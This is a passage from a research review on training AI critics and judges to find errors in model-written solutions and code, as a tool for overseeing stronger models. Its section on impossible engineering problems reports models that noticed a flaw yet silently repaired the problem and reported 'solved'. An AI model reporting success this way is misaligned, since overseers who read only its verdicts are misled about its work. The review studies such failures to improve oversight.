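Tang and colleagues tested whether the reference helped by training critics on three kinds of critique, using the same problems and solutions. Contrastive critiques came from the process above. The model wrote direct critiques without a reference. For injected-bug critiques, it put an error into a correct solution, then critiqued and corrected the result.

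They scored the critics in two ways. Correction accuracy is the share of cases in which the critic's correction reached the right answer. This measures problem solving as much as error detection, because a critic could ignore the solution it was given and work the problem out afresh. The second measure, F1, is closer to an overseer's job. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) gives the usual definition, which combines the critic's accuracy on flawed solutions (a) with its accuracy on correct ones (b):

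F1 = 2ab / (a + b)

On a flawed solution, the critic has to find the first wrong step. Tang and colleagues accepted an answer one step too early or too late, but also required a successful correction, because critics sometimes pointed to the right step without understanding the mistake. The F1 score combines accuracy on flawed solutions with accuracy on correct ones, and is low if either is low. A critic with 30% accuracy on flawed solutions and 90% on correct ones has an average of 60% but an F1 of 45%, and a critic that approves everything has an F1 of 0.

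| Critiques used for training | Correction accuracy | Error-location F1 |
|---|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 53.0% | 37.8% |
| Direct, up to 170,000 examples | levelled off at about 55.1% | levelled off at about 38.7% |
| Injected bugs, 170,000 examples | 49.0% | unstable |
| Contrastive, 170,000 examples | 58.3% | 45.1% |

Training on contrastive critiques raised F1 by about seven percentage points, while training on direct critiques raised it by about one. With only 10,000 examples, contrastive critiques reached 56.8% and 40.2%, better than direct critiques at any training set size. Tang and colleagues report no repeated training runs, so the smallest differences could be chance, but the advantage of contrastive critiques on F1 is probably real. They attribute it to the direct critic often approving solutions without properly checking them, which left little to learn from its critiques.

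Without the filter, training on 10,000 contrastive critiques gave an F1 of 37.2%, slightly below the original model's. A reference solution alone was therefore not enough to improve the critic, at least with that much data.

This comparison doesn't show which part of the process helps most, since the reference gives the model both an answer key and something to compare. Two studies of a related method offer a clue, although they trained models to solve problems, not to critique. In *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation* (2026), a model learned from feedback on its own attempts, either a reference solution or a step-by-step critique from a critic that had seen both the attempt and the reference. According to the review *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), the critique led to accuracy 5.27 percentage points higher than the reference solution did.

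*A Privileged Teacher That Only Scores Cannot Search* (2026) suggests why. A teacher model that had the reference did not reliably single out the errors in a student model's attempt when it only scored each piece, but it could find them when it wrote a critique. The training evidence comes from only 320 puzzles, but it fits the research on people, who also seem to need to match two solutions step by step rather than just see both.

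The poor result for injected bugs needs a different explanation, since the model inserted these errors itself and its critiques should locate them correctly. Tang and colleagues found that the model's bugs were simple and repetitive. Most were basic arithmetic errors or confusions between variables, while errors in real solutions are more varied and subtle.

Mahmud's study supports part of this explanation. For 42 of the circuit designs, the study included both a real bug, written by an AI system, and an artificial one, made by changing a single operator. The 12 models missed the real bugs in 28 of 504 checks and the artificial ones in 9 of 504. Simple artificial bugs are evidently easier to catch, so practice on them may not prepare a critic for real ones.

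But realistic errors may not be enough either. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) trained a model on multiplications with about 100,000 artificial errors, which covered nearly all the mistakes in a sample of the model's own work. The model still did not learn to correct itself. This result makes Tang and colleagues' explanation less certain but does not refute it, because correcting one's own work midway is a different task from critiquing someone else's.

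### When people plant the errors

Planted errors worked much better in an earlier project at OpenAI. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained CriticGPT, a GPT-4-based critic of code. They paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written. For example, a contractor could change a function that makes several separate empty lists so that it makes several references to a single list. The program would still run, but a change made through one reference would appear in all of them.

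Contractors described each bug as if they had found it in a code review. They also had to check that an existing AI critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts, although the researchers did not enforce this strictly. Each contractor then compared four critiques of the altered code, including their own description. McAleese and colleagues trained a reward model to predict the contractors' ratings, and used its scores for reinforcement learning.

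CriticGPT caught many more inserted bugs than contractors who reviewed the code without help. These contractors had a median of five years' Python experience and spent about 50 minutes on each review. Other contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time. ChatGPT, which had no special training as a critic, also caught far more inserted bugs than the unaided contractors. Much of CriticGPT's advantage over people therefore came from the underlying model.

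The results on code with natural errors are harder to interpret. McAleese and colleagues state in their summary that people preferred the model's critiques to human ones in 63% of cases, but OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4’s mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) gives the same figure for a comparison with ChatGPT's critiques.

The critics also invented problems and raised trivial ones much more often than people did. Contractors who started with a CriticGPT critique they could edit wrote more comprehensive reviews than contractors working alone. The assisted contractors caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT and invented fewer problems. Reviewers preferred their reviews to those of unassisted contractors more than 60% of the time. Because all the test code contained a known bug, these tests can't show how often CriticGPT would object to sound code.

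McAleese and colleagues could partly control how readily the critic reported problems. They generated several critiques for each program and selected one based on its predicted rating plus an adjustable bonus for the number of problems it raised. With a larger bonus, the selected critiques identified more bugs but also made more false claims.

The best setting depends on who uses the critic. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe a later OpenAI code reviewer that was handling more than 100,000 outside code changes a day by October 2025. They accepted somewhat more missed bugs in return for fewer false alarms, because engineers stop using a noisy tool. For automated checks during other models' training, they prefer to catch as many errors as possible.

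The CriticGPT and SCRIT results don't necessarily conflict, because their planted errors differed in more than who made them. CriticGPT's contractors tested their bugs against a critic, whereas SCRIT's model did not test its errors. When McAleese and colleagues left the altered code out of CriticGPT's training data, the critics did much worse on both kinds of bug in automated tests. They suspect that contractors agreed less about which critique was better when they had no known bug to check it against. A planted bug therefore gives the people who grade critiques an answer key, much as a reference solution does for the model that writes critiques in SCRIT.

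McAleese and colleagues suggested training models to insert subtle errors instead of paying people to do it. *SPC* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) did this with two competing models. One rewrote a correct step as a wrong one, and the other, the critic, had to detect the error. The writer gained a point when the critic missed the error and lost one when the critic caught it. To check that the rewritten step was wrong, the researchers had a third model finish the solution several times from each version. They used a pair only if this model succeeded at least 75% of the time from the original step and never from the rewritten one. Over two rounds, the critic's accuracy at judging steps rose from 70.8% to 77.7% on a set of solutions with human-labelled errors.

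Machine-made errors can therefore train a critic as long as they don't become too easy. A simpler precaution is to control their variety. *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (2026) adjusted the mix of 20,000 artificial errors so that the most common kinds did not dominate.

### Choosing which critiques to reward

SCRIT's filter keeps critiques with a sound correction. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Critique to Verify*, used a looser test. They gave a small model a correct solution and had it write critiques without mentioning that solution. They kept a critique if its final verdict was right, so a critique could pass even if it approved every step and rejected only the answer.

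Fine-tuning on these critiques did little by itself. Yang and colleagues used the critics to help choose among 16 solutions to each problem. With their smaller models, a simple majority vote chose the right answer 55.7% of the time, compared with 55.5% when the fine-tuned critic weighted the votes. Reinforcement learning raised the critic's result to 58.2%. They had to balance the data for reinforcement learning because most of the original critiques concerned incorrect solutions, and a critic trained on the unbalanced set learned to reject everything.

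*Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applied a similar sequence to computer code, with test results in place of a reference solution. A model wrote critiques after seeing how a program had failed. The researchers then removed the test results and trained the model on the critiques, which raised its score for telling working programs from broken ones from 61 to 69. But when another copy of the model used the critiques to revise its programs, the share that worked rose only from 7.9% to 8.4%. Xie and colleagues then rewarded the model for critiques that led to a working revision. This raised the share to 11.8% but hardly changed the model's score for telling working programs from broken ones.

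Fine-tuning mainly taught the critic to judge answers, and reinforcement learning then taught it to give useful advice. In one example from *Critique-RL* (2025), a critic detected an error but gave such poor advice that the revised answer was still wrong.

Shao and colleagues trained a critic of mathematical proofs without reference solutions. Experts gave each proof a score of 0, 0.5 or 1, and the critic earned more reward the closer its own score came. But a critic could give a flawed proof the right low score and justify it with faults that did not exist. The researchers therefore trained a second critic to check whether the reported faults were real, and made the reward depend on this check as well. The second critic's average rating of the critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the first critic's scores were no less accurate. The true improvement in the critiques may be smaller, because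 the second critic's ratings were also part of the reward. Still, the project shows that developers can train a critic without solution pairs if they can obtain expert scores.

### Training a judge on its own opposed judgements

SCRIT and CriticGPT examine one solution at a time. *Learning LLM-as-a-Judge for Preference Alignment* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained a judge called Con-J to choose the better of two answers and explain its choice. This is easier than finding an error in a single answer, because the judge always has to prefer one of the two.

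For each question, Ye and colleagues had two answers and a human label for the better one. They asked a model to judge each pair eight times. When it preferred the same answer every time, they got the opposite judgement by telling it to prefer the other answer. For the jacket problem, a correct judgement might be that the second answer takes 25% of the old price and the first is better. A wrong one might be that a 25% cut and a 25% rise should cancel out, so the second is better.

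They trained the judge on these opposed judgements with direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that makes one text more likely relative to another. For each pair, the training reduces this quantity, known as the loss:

loss = −log σ( η log [π(j⁺|p) / π₀(j⁺|p)] − η log [π(j⁻|p) / π₀(j⁻|p)] ) − α log π(j⁺|p)

Here p is the prompt, which contains the question and both answers, and j⁺ and j⁻ are the right and wrong judgements. π is the probability that the model in training writes a given judgement, and π₀ is the same probability for the original model. The function σ converts any number into a value between 0 and 1, and η sets the strength of the comparison. The last term, which has a small weight α, adds ordinary fine-tuning on the right judgement.

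Before training, the two models are identical, so both ratios are 1 and the DPO part of the loss is −log 0.5, or about 0.69. If η is 1 and training doubles the probability of the right judgement and halves that of the wrong one, the DPO part falls to −log 0.8, or about 0.22. Making both judgements more likely by the same factor would not change the DPO part.

Ordinary fine-tuning lacks this protection. For some questions, the right judgement is "Answer 1 has a logical error, so answer 2 is better", and for others it is the reverse. A model that imitates only right judgements can learn their shared wording without learning which one applies. In Ye and colleagues' tests, the original model chose the better answer to mathematics questions 63.4% of the time. Fine-tuning on right judgements alone raised this to 64.2%, and the full method raised it to 85.0%. The gains were similar in creative writing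 and smaller in coding.

*PRO-Step* (2026) found the same ranking for models that answer questions by looking up information. Training on pairs of good and bad steps did best, followed by good steps only, then separate steps labelled good or bad. This suggests that the pairing matters as well as the presence of bad examples.

Ye and colleagues also tested how easily a judge picks up irrelevant habits from its training data. They altered some of the data so that the preferred answers were longer or had a particular format, and reversed the pattern in the test. This affected Con-J less than a conventional model that only gives each answer a numerical score. The written reasons seem to have helped more than the opposed judgements. A version of Con-J that gave its choice without reasons did significantly worse on the reversed test once more than a fifth of the data had the format bias, or more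 than a third had the length bias. When all the training data favoured long answers, the judge with reasons chose correctly 59% of the time on unaltered test pairs where the shorter answer was better, compared with 47% for the judge without reasons.

As training went on, Con-J's reasons became more accurate on average, but they also matched its choices less consistently. Ye and colleagues suspect this happened because the human labels covered only the choice. A supervisor who relies on such a judge's explanations would need to test them separately from its choices, as Mahmud did for the circuit reviewers. One of those models, Llama 3.3 70B, flagged 74% of the buggy designs but correctly explained the bug in only 41%.

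### Where the comparison takes place

All of these methods use contrast, but the learner does not always do the comparing.

| | What is compared | What the learner sees in training |
|---|---|---|
| SCRIT | A solution and a reference, by the model that writes the critique | One solution and its critique |
| Con-J | A right and a wrong judgement, by the loss | A question and two answers |
| Person studying a contrasting pair | Two solutions, by the learner | Both solutions |

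SCRIT's critic is trained on critiques written with the help of a reference solution, which the critic itself doesn't see. Its success shows that a reference improves the critiques used for training. It is little evidence on whether learners should study a correct and a flawed solution side by side, which the experiments with decimals and reasoning problems tested. Con-J's judge does see two answers in training, but it also sees two when tested, so the study doesn't show whether practice with pairs improves the checking of single answers.

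The tutor's comparisons can also help a learner solve problems. In *Learning from Contrasts*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a model compare successful and failed attempts at mathematics problems and then write new solutions that avoided the failures. A solver trained on 30,000 of these averaged 50.4% on a range of tests, while one trained on 590,000 ordinary correct solutions averaged 48.3%. The model that made the comparisons was more capable than the one that made the attempts, which may explain some of the benefit.

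Comparison can also help when a model is checking work. When Mahmud showed models both versions of a circuit, most identified the correct one more reliably than when they judged each version alone. But weaker models often changed their choice when the two versions swapped places.

To test more closely how people learn, researchers could train one critic by showing it both solutions together and another by showing it a single solution and its critique, then have each check new solutions alone. None of these studies made that comparison.

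## When a trained AI critic works on new kinds of task

Developers gain little from a critic that can check only problems whose answers they already know. The work that most needs checking will differ from the critic's training examples, and it can differ in five ways. Suppose a critic was trained on flawed solutions to problems like the jacket one, where a shop cuts a price by 25% and then raises it by 25%. It might next meet a new problem of the same sort, such as two pay rises in a row, or a new subject, such as a chemistry calculation. It might also meet a new type of error. If every training error was a miscalculation, the critic could miss the mistake in a solution that calculates correctly but answers a different question. The solution might come from a stronger model than any that wrote the training solutions, with rarer and less obvious mistakes. Finally, there might be no reference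 solution.

SCRIT's critic works without a reference in every test, because Tang and colleagues removed the references before training. Researchers have tested the other kinds of novelty less thoroughly. They usually count how often an answer is right after revision, which measures problem solving as well as error detection.

### From mathematics to science

Tang and colleagues trained their critic on mathematics and also tested it on science questions. On an even mix of correct and incorrect solutions, its average correction accuracy on science rose from 52.8% to 61.4%.

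Most of this gain came from one of the three science tests. The table gives the scores before and after training.

| Test | Incorrect solutions only | Even mix |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-C (school science) | 80.6% → 86.7% | 85.2% → 90.1% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 16.3% → 25.3% | 31.1% → 29.5% |
| MMLU-STEM (science, technology, engineering and mathematics) | 27.4% → 50.7% | 42.1% → 64.7% |

MMLU-STEM accounts for almost nine tenths of the improvement on the even mix, but it is only partly a new subject because it includes mathematics. The GPQA results are more worrying because the critic corrected more of the incorrect solutions after training but scored slightly lower on the even mix. If the incorrect solutions in the two sets were similar, the critic must have made more of the correct ones wrong. Two of the five mathematics tests show the same pattern. Training may therefore have made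 the critic more likely to object on some subjects, but Tang and colleagues do not report the false-alarm rates needed to check this.

Tang and colleagues also trained a separate critic on only 10,000 critiques of science solutions. It scored 67.4% on science, six points above the critic trained on 170,000 mathematics examples. Some skill carries over from mathematics, but examples from the right subject are far more useful. The science critic also scored 61.8% on mathematics, compared with 60.2% for the original model. They report 64.5% for the mathematics critic, but their results for the individual tests average only about 62.5%. By that lower figure, the science critic was almost as good at mathematics as the critic trained on it.

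*CritICL* (2026) found the same ranking with a different method, which gives a model critiques of typical failures to help it solve new problems. Accuracy on mathematics was 59.7% with critiques of mathematical failures, 58.4% with critiques from GPQA and 59.5% with a mixture. The paper suggests that missing constraints and skipped steps occur in both subjects, while misapplied formulas are specific to one subject. The differences are small, and the scores measure problem solving rather than critique.

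*Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) offers more direct evidence about detection. It identifies a pattern in a model's internal activity connected with noticing errors. Strengthening this pattern made every model tested better at detecting errors on ProcessBench, a collection of mathematics solutions in which people have marked the first wrong step, and weakening it made them worse. This worked whether the researchers derived the pattern from school word problems or from harder ones. So models seem to have an ability to detect errors that doesn't depend on one set of problems, although every problem in this test was mathematical.

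### What to put in the training set

Tang and colleagues also varied the mix of examples, using 10,000 critiques each time.

| Training data | Correction accuracy | Error-location F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard mix | 56.8% | 40.2% |
| Two sources of problems instead of nine | 55.4% | 38.8% |
| Problems with the most varied answers | 55.8% | 38.1% |
| Problems with the least varied answers | 56.2% | 42.3% |
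| 75% correct solutions | 55.1% | 38.1% |
| 75% incorrect solutions | 56.6% | 41.0% |
| Solutions from one model instead of seven | 55.9% to 56.5% | 39.2% to 40.9% |

The paper reports no repeated runs or error bars, so it is hard to know which differences are real. As a rough guide, the seven critics in the last row, each trained on solutions by a different model, differ by up to 1.7 points on F1 and 0.6 points on correction accuracy. Narrowing the sources from nine to two lowered both measures by 1.4 points. That loss is within the seven critics' spread on F1 but larger than their spread on correction accuracy, where it looks more convincing.

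Models tend to give many different answers to a hard problem, so the variety of answers is a proxy for difficulty. Critics trained on easier problems located errors better. Tang and colleagues think the model wrote better critiques of the easier problems, perhaps because the concepts in those problems are clearer.

Critics also did better when most of the training solutions were incorrect than when most were correct. This seems to conflict with the studies of faces and X-rays, where learners who had seen few sound items raised many false alarms. The results probably differ because the learners started with different biases. The untrained model tended to approve everything and needed more practice at objecting, whereas a checker who already rejects too much sound work may need more practice at approving. The F1 score would reveal a critic that merely rejected more, but separate results for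 correct and incorrect solutions would make the change easier to interpret.

The choice of model to write the training solutions made little difference. Critics trained on the mistakes of a model with 1.5 billion parameters did about as well as critics trained on the mistakes of much larger models. This is mildly encouraging for anyone who must check the work of a stronger model, but Tang and colleagues did not separately test critics on solutions from models stronger than those in the training data.

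### Why small edits can teach too narrow a lesson

Researchers in text classification had already studied what happens when training pairs are too alike. In counterfactually augmented data, a person edits an example just enough to change its correct label, and a model trains on both versions. Researchers hoped that models would learn what determines the label and ignore coincidences, such as a word that happens to occur more often with one label.

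*An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Joshi and He, 2021) explains why this often failed. In one of its examples, the first sentence describes a lady standing next to her two children, who are eating a pizza. A model has to decide whether a second sentence follows from the first.

| Version | Second sentence | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Original | The two children near the lady are eating something. | Follows |
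| Verb edited | The two children near the lady are drinking something. | Contradicts |
| Number edited | The three children near the lady are eating something. | Contradicts |

Suppose a model trains only on the original sentence and the version with a different verb. The verb changes with the label, but "two" appears once with each label, so it doesn't help predict the label. The model learns to rely on the verb and may then miss the change from "two" to "three". A model trained on ordinary sentences might have learned to use both the verb and the number.

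Joshi and He make the argument precise for a simple linear model, which adds up clues according to how well each one predicts the label. Some clues are reliable and others are coincidences that disappear in the test. Editing every reliable clue teaches the model to ignore the coincidences, as intended. Editing only some of them teaches it to ignore the remaining reliable clues too. Let s be the edited clues' share of the reliable clues' total strength (measured as a sum of squares). When the reliable and the coincidental clues are equally strong overall, training on edited pairs does more harm than good if

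s < (1 + √13) / 6 ≈ 0.77

In this model, edits that cover three quarters of the real evidence can therefore be worse than no edits at all.

Joshi and He's experiments with real sentences showed the same problem. Each model trained on 1,400 examples, and the scores are averages of five runs. Models trained on pairs that differed by inserted words scored 79% on new pairs of that kind. On pairs that differed by a replaced word, they scored 68%, compared with 75% for models trained on ordinary sentences. On pairs that differed by a negation, they scored 55%, compared with 69%. Models trained on pairs in which editors had replaced whole phrases did better on several unseen kinds of edit, probably because this category includes many different changes. When Joshi and He added more kinds of edit without adding more examples, accuracy on a separate collection of sentences rose.

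Other early studies had similar results. *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (2020) found that edited examples helped no more than the same number of ordinary ones and could make models less robust. In *CORE* (2022), Dixit, Paranjape and colleagues based their edits on naturally occurring text to make them more diverse, and their models generalized better than models trained on other augmented data. *CATfOOD* (2023) reported that diverse edits written by language models improved performance on five of six unfamiliar question-answering datasets.

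Newer models make minimal edits easier to produce. In *iFlip* (Wang, Wang and Feldhus, 2026), a language model revised its edits in response to feedback until they changed the label. Training on these edits substantially improved performance and robustness. Minimal edits can therefore help, provided that they are valid and varied.

These studies trained models to assign labels, and a critic that also explains errors might learn something broader. But the warning also applies to collections of planted errors. If every flawed solution differs from its reference by one wrong sign, a critic can score well by checking signs, without learning to spot unjustified assumptions.

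Close edits are more clearly useful for testing, because the researcher knows what has changed. *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers* (2025) describes small edits that break the link between a paper's results and its conclusions. Human annotators agreed that about 90% of the edits damaged a paper's soundness. According to the paper, AI reviewers failed to detect the faulty reasoning. A critic's success on school mathematics is therefore weak evidence of how it would do on a research paper.

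### Good advice from poor judges

*Critique-RL*, a paper from the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, shows why a rise in correct answers may not mean that a critic has become better at detecting errors. One model answers a problem, a critic judges the answer and gives advice, and the first model then revises. The researchers first rewarded the critic according to whether the revised answer was right. Some versions of this reward produced critics that encouraged the first model to keep its answer. Another produced critics that pushed for more changes, which fixed more wrong answers but also spoiled more right ones. In each case, the critic became better at judging one kind of answer, right or wrong, and worse at judging the other, which looks more like a shift in response bias than a gain in sensitivity.

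The researchers therefore trained the critic in two stages, rewarding it at first only for judging answers correctly, and then also for successful revisions. With a 7-billion-parameter model and familiar types of problem, the critic judged answers correctly 85% of the time, compared with 68% for a critic that had only imitated sample critiques. After revision, 58% of the answers were right with the new critic and 52% with the imitating one.

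The paper also tests these critics on two unfamiliar collections of problems. On SVAMP, a set of simple word problems, accuracy was 80.3% before any critique, 83.0% after critiques from the imitating critic and 89.7% after critiques from the new one. On TheoremQA, where each problem calls for a theorem, the figures were 19.4%, 20.5% and 21.4%. The new critic thus helped a lot on the easy problems but very little on the hard ones. These are the best results reached during training, reported without error bars, so a difference of a point or so is hard to trust. The main results on these collections cover only the answers, so it is unclear how much of the critic's better judgement carried over.

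An additional test suggests that a critic's advice can help on new kinds of task even when the critic can't reliably judge whether answers are correct. When a stronger model, trained for long reasoning, wrote the answers to TheoremQA, the critic judged only 51.13% of them correctly, barely better than chance. Yet accuracy was 8.75 points higher after revision, perhaps because a capable model may only need a reason to recheck its work.

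Jin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, base a method of oversight on this possibility. A weaker model criticises a stronger model's answer, and the stronger model revises it. The critic only has to point the stronger model in a useful direction, and doesn't have to know the answer or find every error. On 60 competition problems, the weaker model solved 40.0% alone. The stronger model solved 71.7% alone and 75.0% after the critiques, a difference of two problems. The stronger model's score also rose from 50.5% to 52.0% on graduate-level science questions, and from 61.6% to 72.1% on a test of following detailed instructions.

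These experiments lack an important control, because the stronger model never revised its work without a critique. On the instruction test, even the worst critiques seemed to help. Jin and colleagues picked critiques that had turned a right answer into a wrong one, where they could find any, and reused them on the model's other attempts at the same task. At least one of 16 attempts succeeded 88.0% of the time with these critiques, compared with 77.8% when the model did not revise its answers. Having a second try probably explains much of that improvement. But on the science questions, the worst critiques removed the benefit entirely, so the content of the critiques did matter there.

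Jin and colleagues then trained the stronger model to answer as it would after a critique, without seeing one. They kept only critiques that had led to a correct revision. Selecting these critiques requires an answer key, which people overseeing a stronger model often lack. Average accuracy on 121 held-out science questions rose from 38.2% to a peak of 42.7%, then fell to 39.3% by the end of training. Neither part of the study measured how often the weak critic found a real error.

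A critic could also look better or worse depending on how easily the answer's author gives way, even if the critic's judgements stayed the same. In *ReCrit*, Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) challenged models' answers to science questions and recorded how the answers changed. On biomedical questions, the large model Qwen3-max corrected its answer in 4.7% of cases and abandoned a right answer in 7.0%. Training smaller models to imitate good answers tended to increase both kinds of change, and rewarding only the final answer hardly affected the balance between them. Rewarding corrections and separately penalising abandoned right answers raised the average net benefit of a challenge from about 0.1 to 4.2 percentage points.

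### Noticing a flaw and still reporting success

An overseer also has to turn what they notice into a decision. Yang and Wang (2026), in *Language Models Can Notice an Impossible Engineering Problem*, show that models can fail at this step. They gave 14 models 30 pairs of mechanics problems, each with a valid problem and a copy made impossible by changing one value or assumption. In one pair, a beam rests on a bed that can push it up but not pull it down. The loads make the beam's left end rise by 3.49 mm, but in the impossible copy a gauge shows that end moving down by 2.84 mm. Two independent methods of calculation confirmed the answer to every valid problem and that every altered copy was impossible.

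The models had to end each reply with the status "solved" or "cannot solve", and the instructions did not warn them about flawed problems. Three recent Anthropic models (Fable 5.1, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5) received 90 flawed problems in total and failed to reject 12. All 12 replies stated the flaw. In 11, the model repaired the problem, answered the repaired version and reported "solved".

A person who read the whole reply would find out about the repair, but a program that read only the status would miss it. In five cases, the structured part of the reply didn't mention the repair either. Saunders and colleagues found the reverse with summaries, where models could detect some flaws they couldn't describe.

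Yang and Wang used AI raters to decide whether a reply stated the flaw, and no human expert checked these labels. Eight of the 12 misses involved the beam and the gauge, where it is natural for an engineer to ignore a faulty reading. Other models did fail to detect the flaws. Sonnet 5 often made the calculation that should have exposed the flaw and then drew the wrong conclusion. By contrast, GPT-6-Astra and Opus 5.5 rejected all 30 flawed problems.

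A model that solved more problems was not always better at rejecting flawed items. GPT-5.5 solved 16 of 25 separate problems and rejected 28 of the 30 flawed items, while Opus 4.8 solved 19 problems but rejected only 7 flawed items.

Yang and Wang then retested four models with a reply format that replaced "cannot solve" with "flawed" and asked for the type of defect and a reason. The table compares the two formats. Sonnet 5's figures cover only 16 pairs because a usage limit interrupted its test.

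| Model | Flawed problems rejected: "cannot solve" → "flawed" | Valid problems solved: "cannot solve" → "flawed" |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 12 → 30 of 30 | 28 → 30 of 30 |
| Opus 4.8 | 9 → 30 of 30 | 24 → 19 of 30 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 27 → 30 of 30 | 29 → 25 of 30 |
| Sonnet 5 | 0 → 15 of 16 | 11 → 7 of 16 |

The study includes valid twins, so we can check whether the new format only made models more likely to object. Opus 4.8 rejected no valid problems under the old format and two under the new one. With the usual correction for extreme rates, its d′ rises from about 1.6 to 3.5, meaning it separated flawed from valid problems better, and its c falls from about 1.3 to −0.4, meaning it also objected more readily. Asking for a defect may have prompted the model to check. The d′ and c values are rough because there were only 30 pairs. The model also solved fewer valid problems under the new format.

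Single runs can also be misleading. With the old format, Opus 5 rejected 23, 26 and 29 flawed problems in three earlier runs but only 12 in the retest. Yang and Wang could not tell whether the model had changed or its results varied more between runs than they had realised.

These models were solving problems and had no special training as critics, but developers who test a critic on new tasks could easily make the same scoring mistake. To avoid it, they would need to record the written criticism and the final verdict separately, and to include correct work in the test.

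### Does the analogy with human learning hold?

Research on people suggests that pairs of correct and flawed work teach best when their steps line up closely, the cases vary, the errors are realistic, an explanation follows the comparison, and teachers withdraw support gradually. Each principle leads to a prediction about AI critics, but researchers have tested some of these far better than others.

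If close alignment matters, a critic should learn more from a reference that uses the same method as the flawed solution than from one that uses a different method. Tang and colleagues chose references at random from the correct solutions and did not compare close references with distant ones. The edited sentences provide some evidence against the principle, since models often learned less from closely matched pairs than from ordinary examples. But those pairs also contained few kinds of edit, so we can't tell whether closeness or lack of variety caused the poor results. A fair test would vary how closely the solutions match while keeping the types of error the same.

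A looser form of comparison may still help. *VERITAS* (2025) describes two small critics that scored image-and-text data. One learned to imitate a stronger model's scores, and its correlation with the reference ratings fell from 0.69 on familiar data to 0.31 on a new kind. The other was trained with a form of reinforcement learning that compares several attempts, and its correlation fell only from 0.72 to 0.63. The researchers attribute the smaller drop to the comparison, but this critic also practised on its own outputs, which alone could have made it more robust.

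The case for variety is stronger. Joshi and He got better results when they used more kinds of edit but kept the number of examples the same, and they repeated their training runs. Tang and colleagues' result with fewer sources suggests that variety also helps critics, as does the good performance of *CritICL*'s mixed critiques. The main confound in the SCRIT experiment is that changing the sources probably also changed the difficulty of the problems. None of these studies shows how many types of error a critic must study before it can recognise a new type.

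A critic trained on mistakes that models actually make should do better on unfamiliar work than one trained on artificial mistakes. SCRIT's poor results with injected bugs fit this prediction, though that test used familiar kinds of problem. *When LLMs Read Tables Carelessly* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence from new tasks. It studies models that misquote a table or leave out rows they need. For example, a model might take an organisation's name from one column and report it as an award from another.

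In one study, a 4-billion-parameter critic was trained on real answers by one model to questions about one collection of tables. Its average F1 for detecting errors across familiar and unfamiliar tests was 78.2%, compared with 69.5% without training. A critic trained on synthetic errors did worse when the subject or the author of the answers was new. Few other tests measure detection directly and include both a new subject and a new author. But real and synthetic errors may also differ in variety and difficulty, so the result doesn't show that realism made the difference.

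Explanations also seem to help critics generalize, at least when critics write their own. *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) compares critics that estimate how likely an unfinished answer is to succeed. Critics that reasoned in words before giving a number were somewhat more accurate on familiar problems than critics that gave only a number. On harder competition problems, their error was less than half as large. *CritiCal* (2025) reports a similar advantage for calibration (how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy). Models trained on written critiques of answers to general-knowledge questions became better calibrated on mathematics, while models trained only on confidence labels became worse.

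Neither result tests the principle from human learning about the order of explanation and comparison. Schwartz and Bransford's students did best when they studied contrasting cases before hearing the explanation. SCRIT roughly reverses this order, since the model describes the key concepts in the reference before it examines the other solution. No one seems to have compared critics trained with each order. Writing an explanation also gives a model more computation before it answers, which could improve its judgement even if the explanation taught it nothing general.

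The principle of gradual removal comes from teaching practices such as leaving more and more steps of a worked example blank. It predicts that a critic would do better if developers first gave it full references, then partial ones, and finally none. Tang and colleagues removed all references at once. They suggest making the problems gradually harder, but this is a different idea and they did not test it.

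*Self-Generated Critiques Boost Reward Modeling for Language Models* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes the nearest parallel, a model called Critic-RM. Its training first emphasizes writing critiques, then gradually shifts to predicting scores for answers. Critic-RM did better than standard methods on familiar and unfamiliar tests. But it still receives its own critique as input when it scores an answer, so the training changes the goal without removing support. No one has yet tested whether a critic benefits from gradually losing its reference.

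A simpler possible explanation is that reference solutions help only because critiques written with them are more often right, and any learner does better with accurate feedback. In the table study, Yang and colleagues used a strong model to label errors, but convincing answers sometimes misled it. When they gave it the right answer to the question, its labels were 92.67% accurate. The model had no second solution to compare with the first, yet its labels were good enough to train a critic that improved on new tasks.

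Two of the SCRIT results also fit this explanation. Filtering out bad critiques improved the critic, and so did training on easier problems, where the model's critiques were more likely to be right. The injected bugs may be a counterexample, since the model had the location of each error, but such simple bugs may not be useful even with accurate labels.

Researchers could separate the two explanations by having one model write critiques with a full reference solution and another write them with only the final answer and the position of the first error. They would keep equally accurate critiques of the same solutions from both models, train a critic on each set, and test both critics on a new subject, including some correct solutions in the test. If the critics did equally well, the reference would have served mainly as an answer key. If the critic trained on critiques written with full references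 had a higher d′, that would be good evidence that comparing solutions adds to what a critic learns.

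## What training has done for people who check AI work

Language models and people often approve flawed work when they haven't been trained as critics. The experts who checked the AI judge EduPanel objected to fewer than half of the planted errors. Lack of knowledge only partly explains this. In two recent experiments, people kept a wrong AI answer even after researching it themselves or when they had the information needed to correct it. Most attempts to train people have taught them something narrower than finding errors, such as which questions a model tends to get wrong.

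### Why people let AI errors stand

In the trial by Bowman and colleagues, people who could question an AI assistant answered more questions correctly than the assistant did alone, which looked like successful oversight. *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed the conversations and suggests a less impressive explanation. On the exam questions, participants who ended with the right answer took an average of 4.5 turns, compared with 5.6 for those who ended with a wrong one. Participants did best on questions where they didn't consult the assistant.

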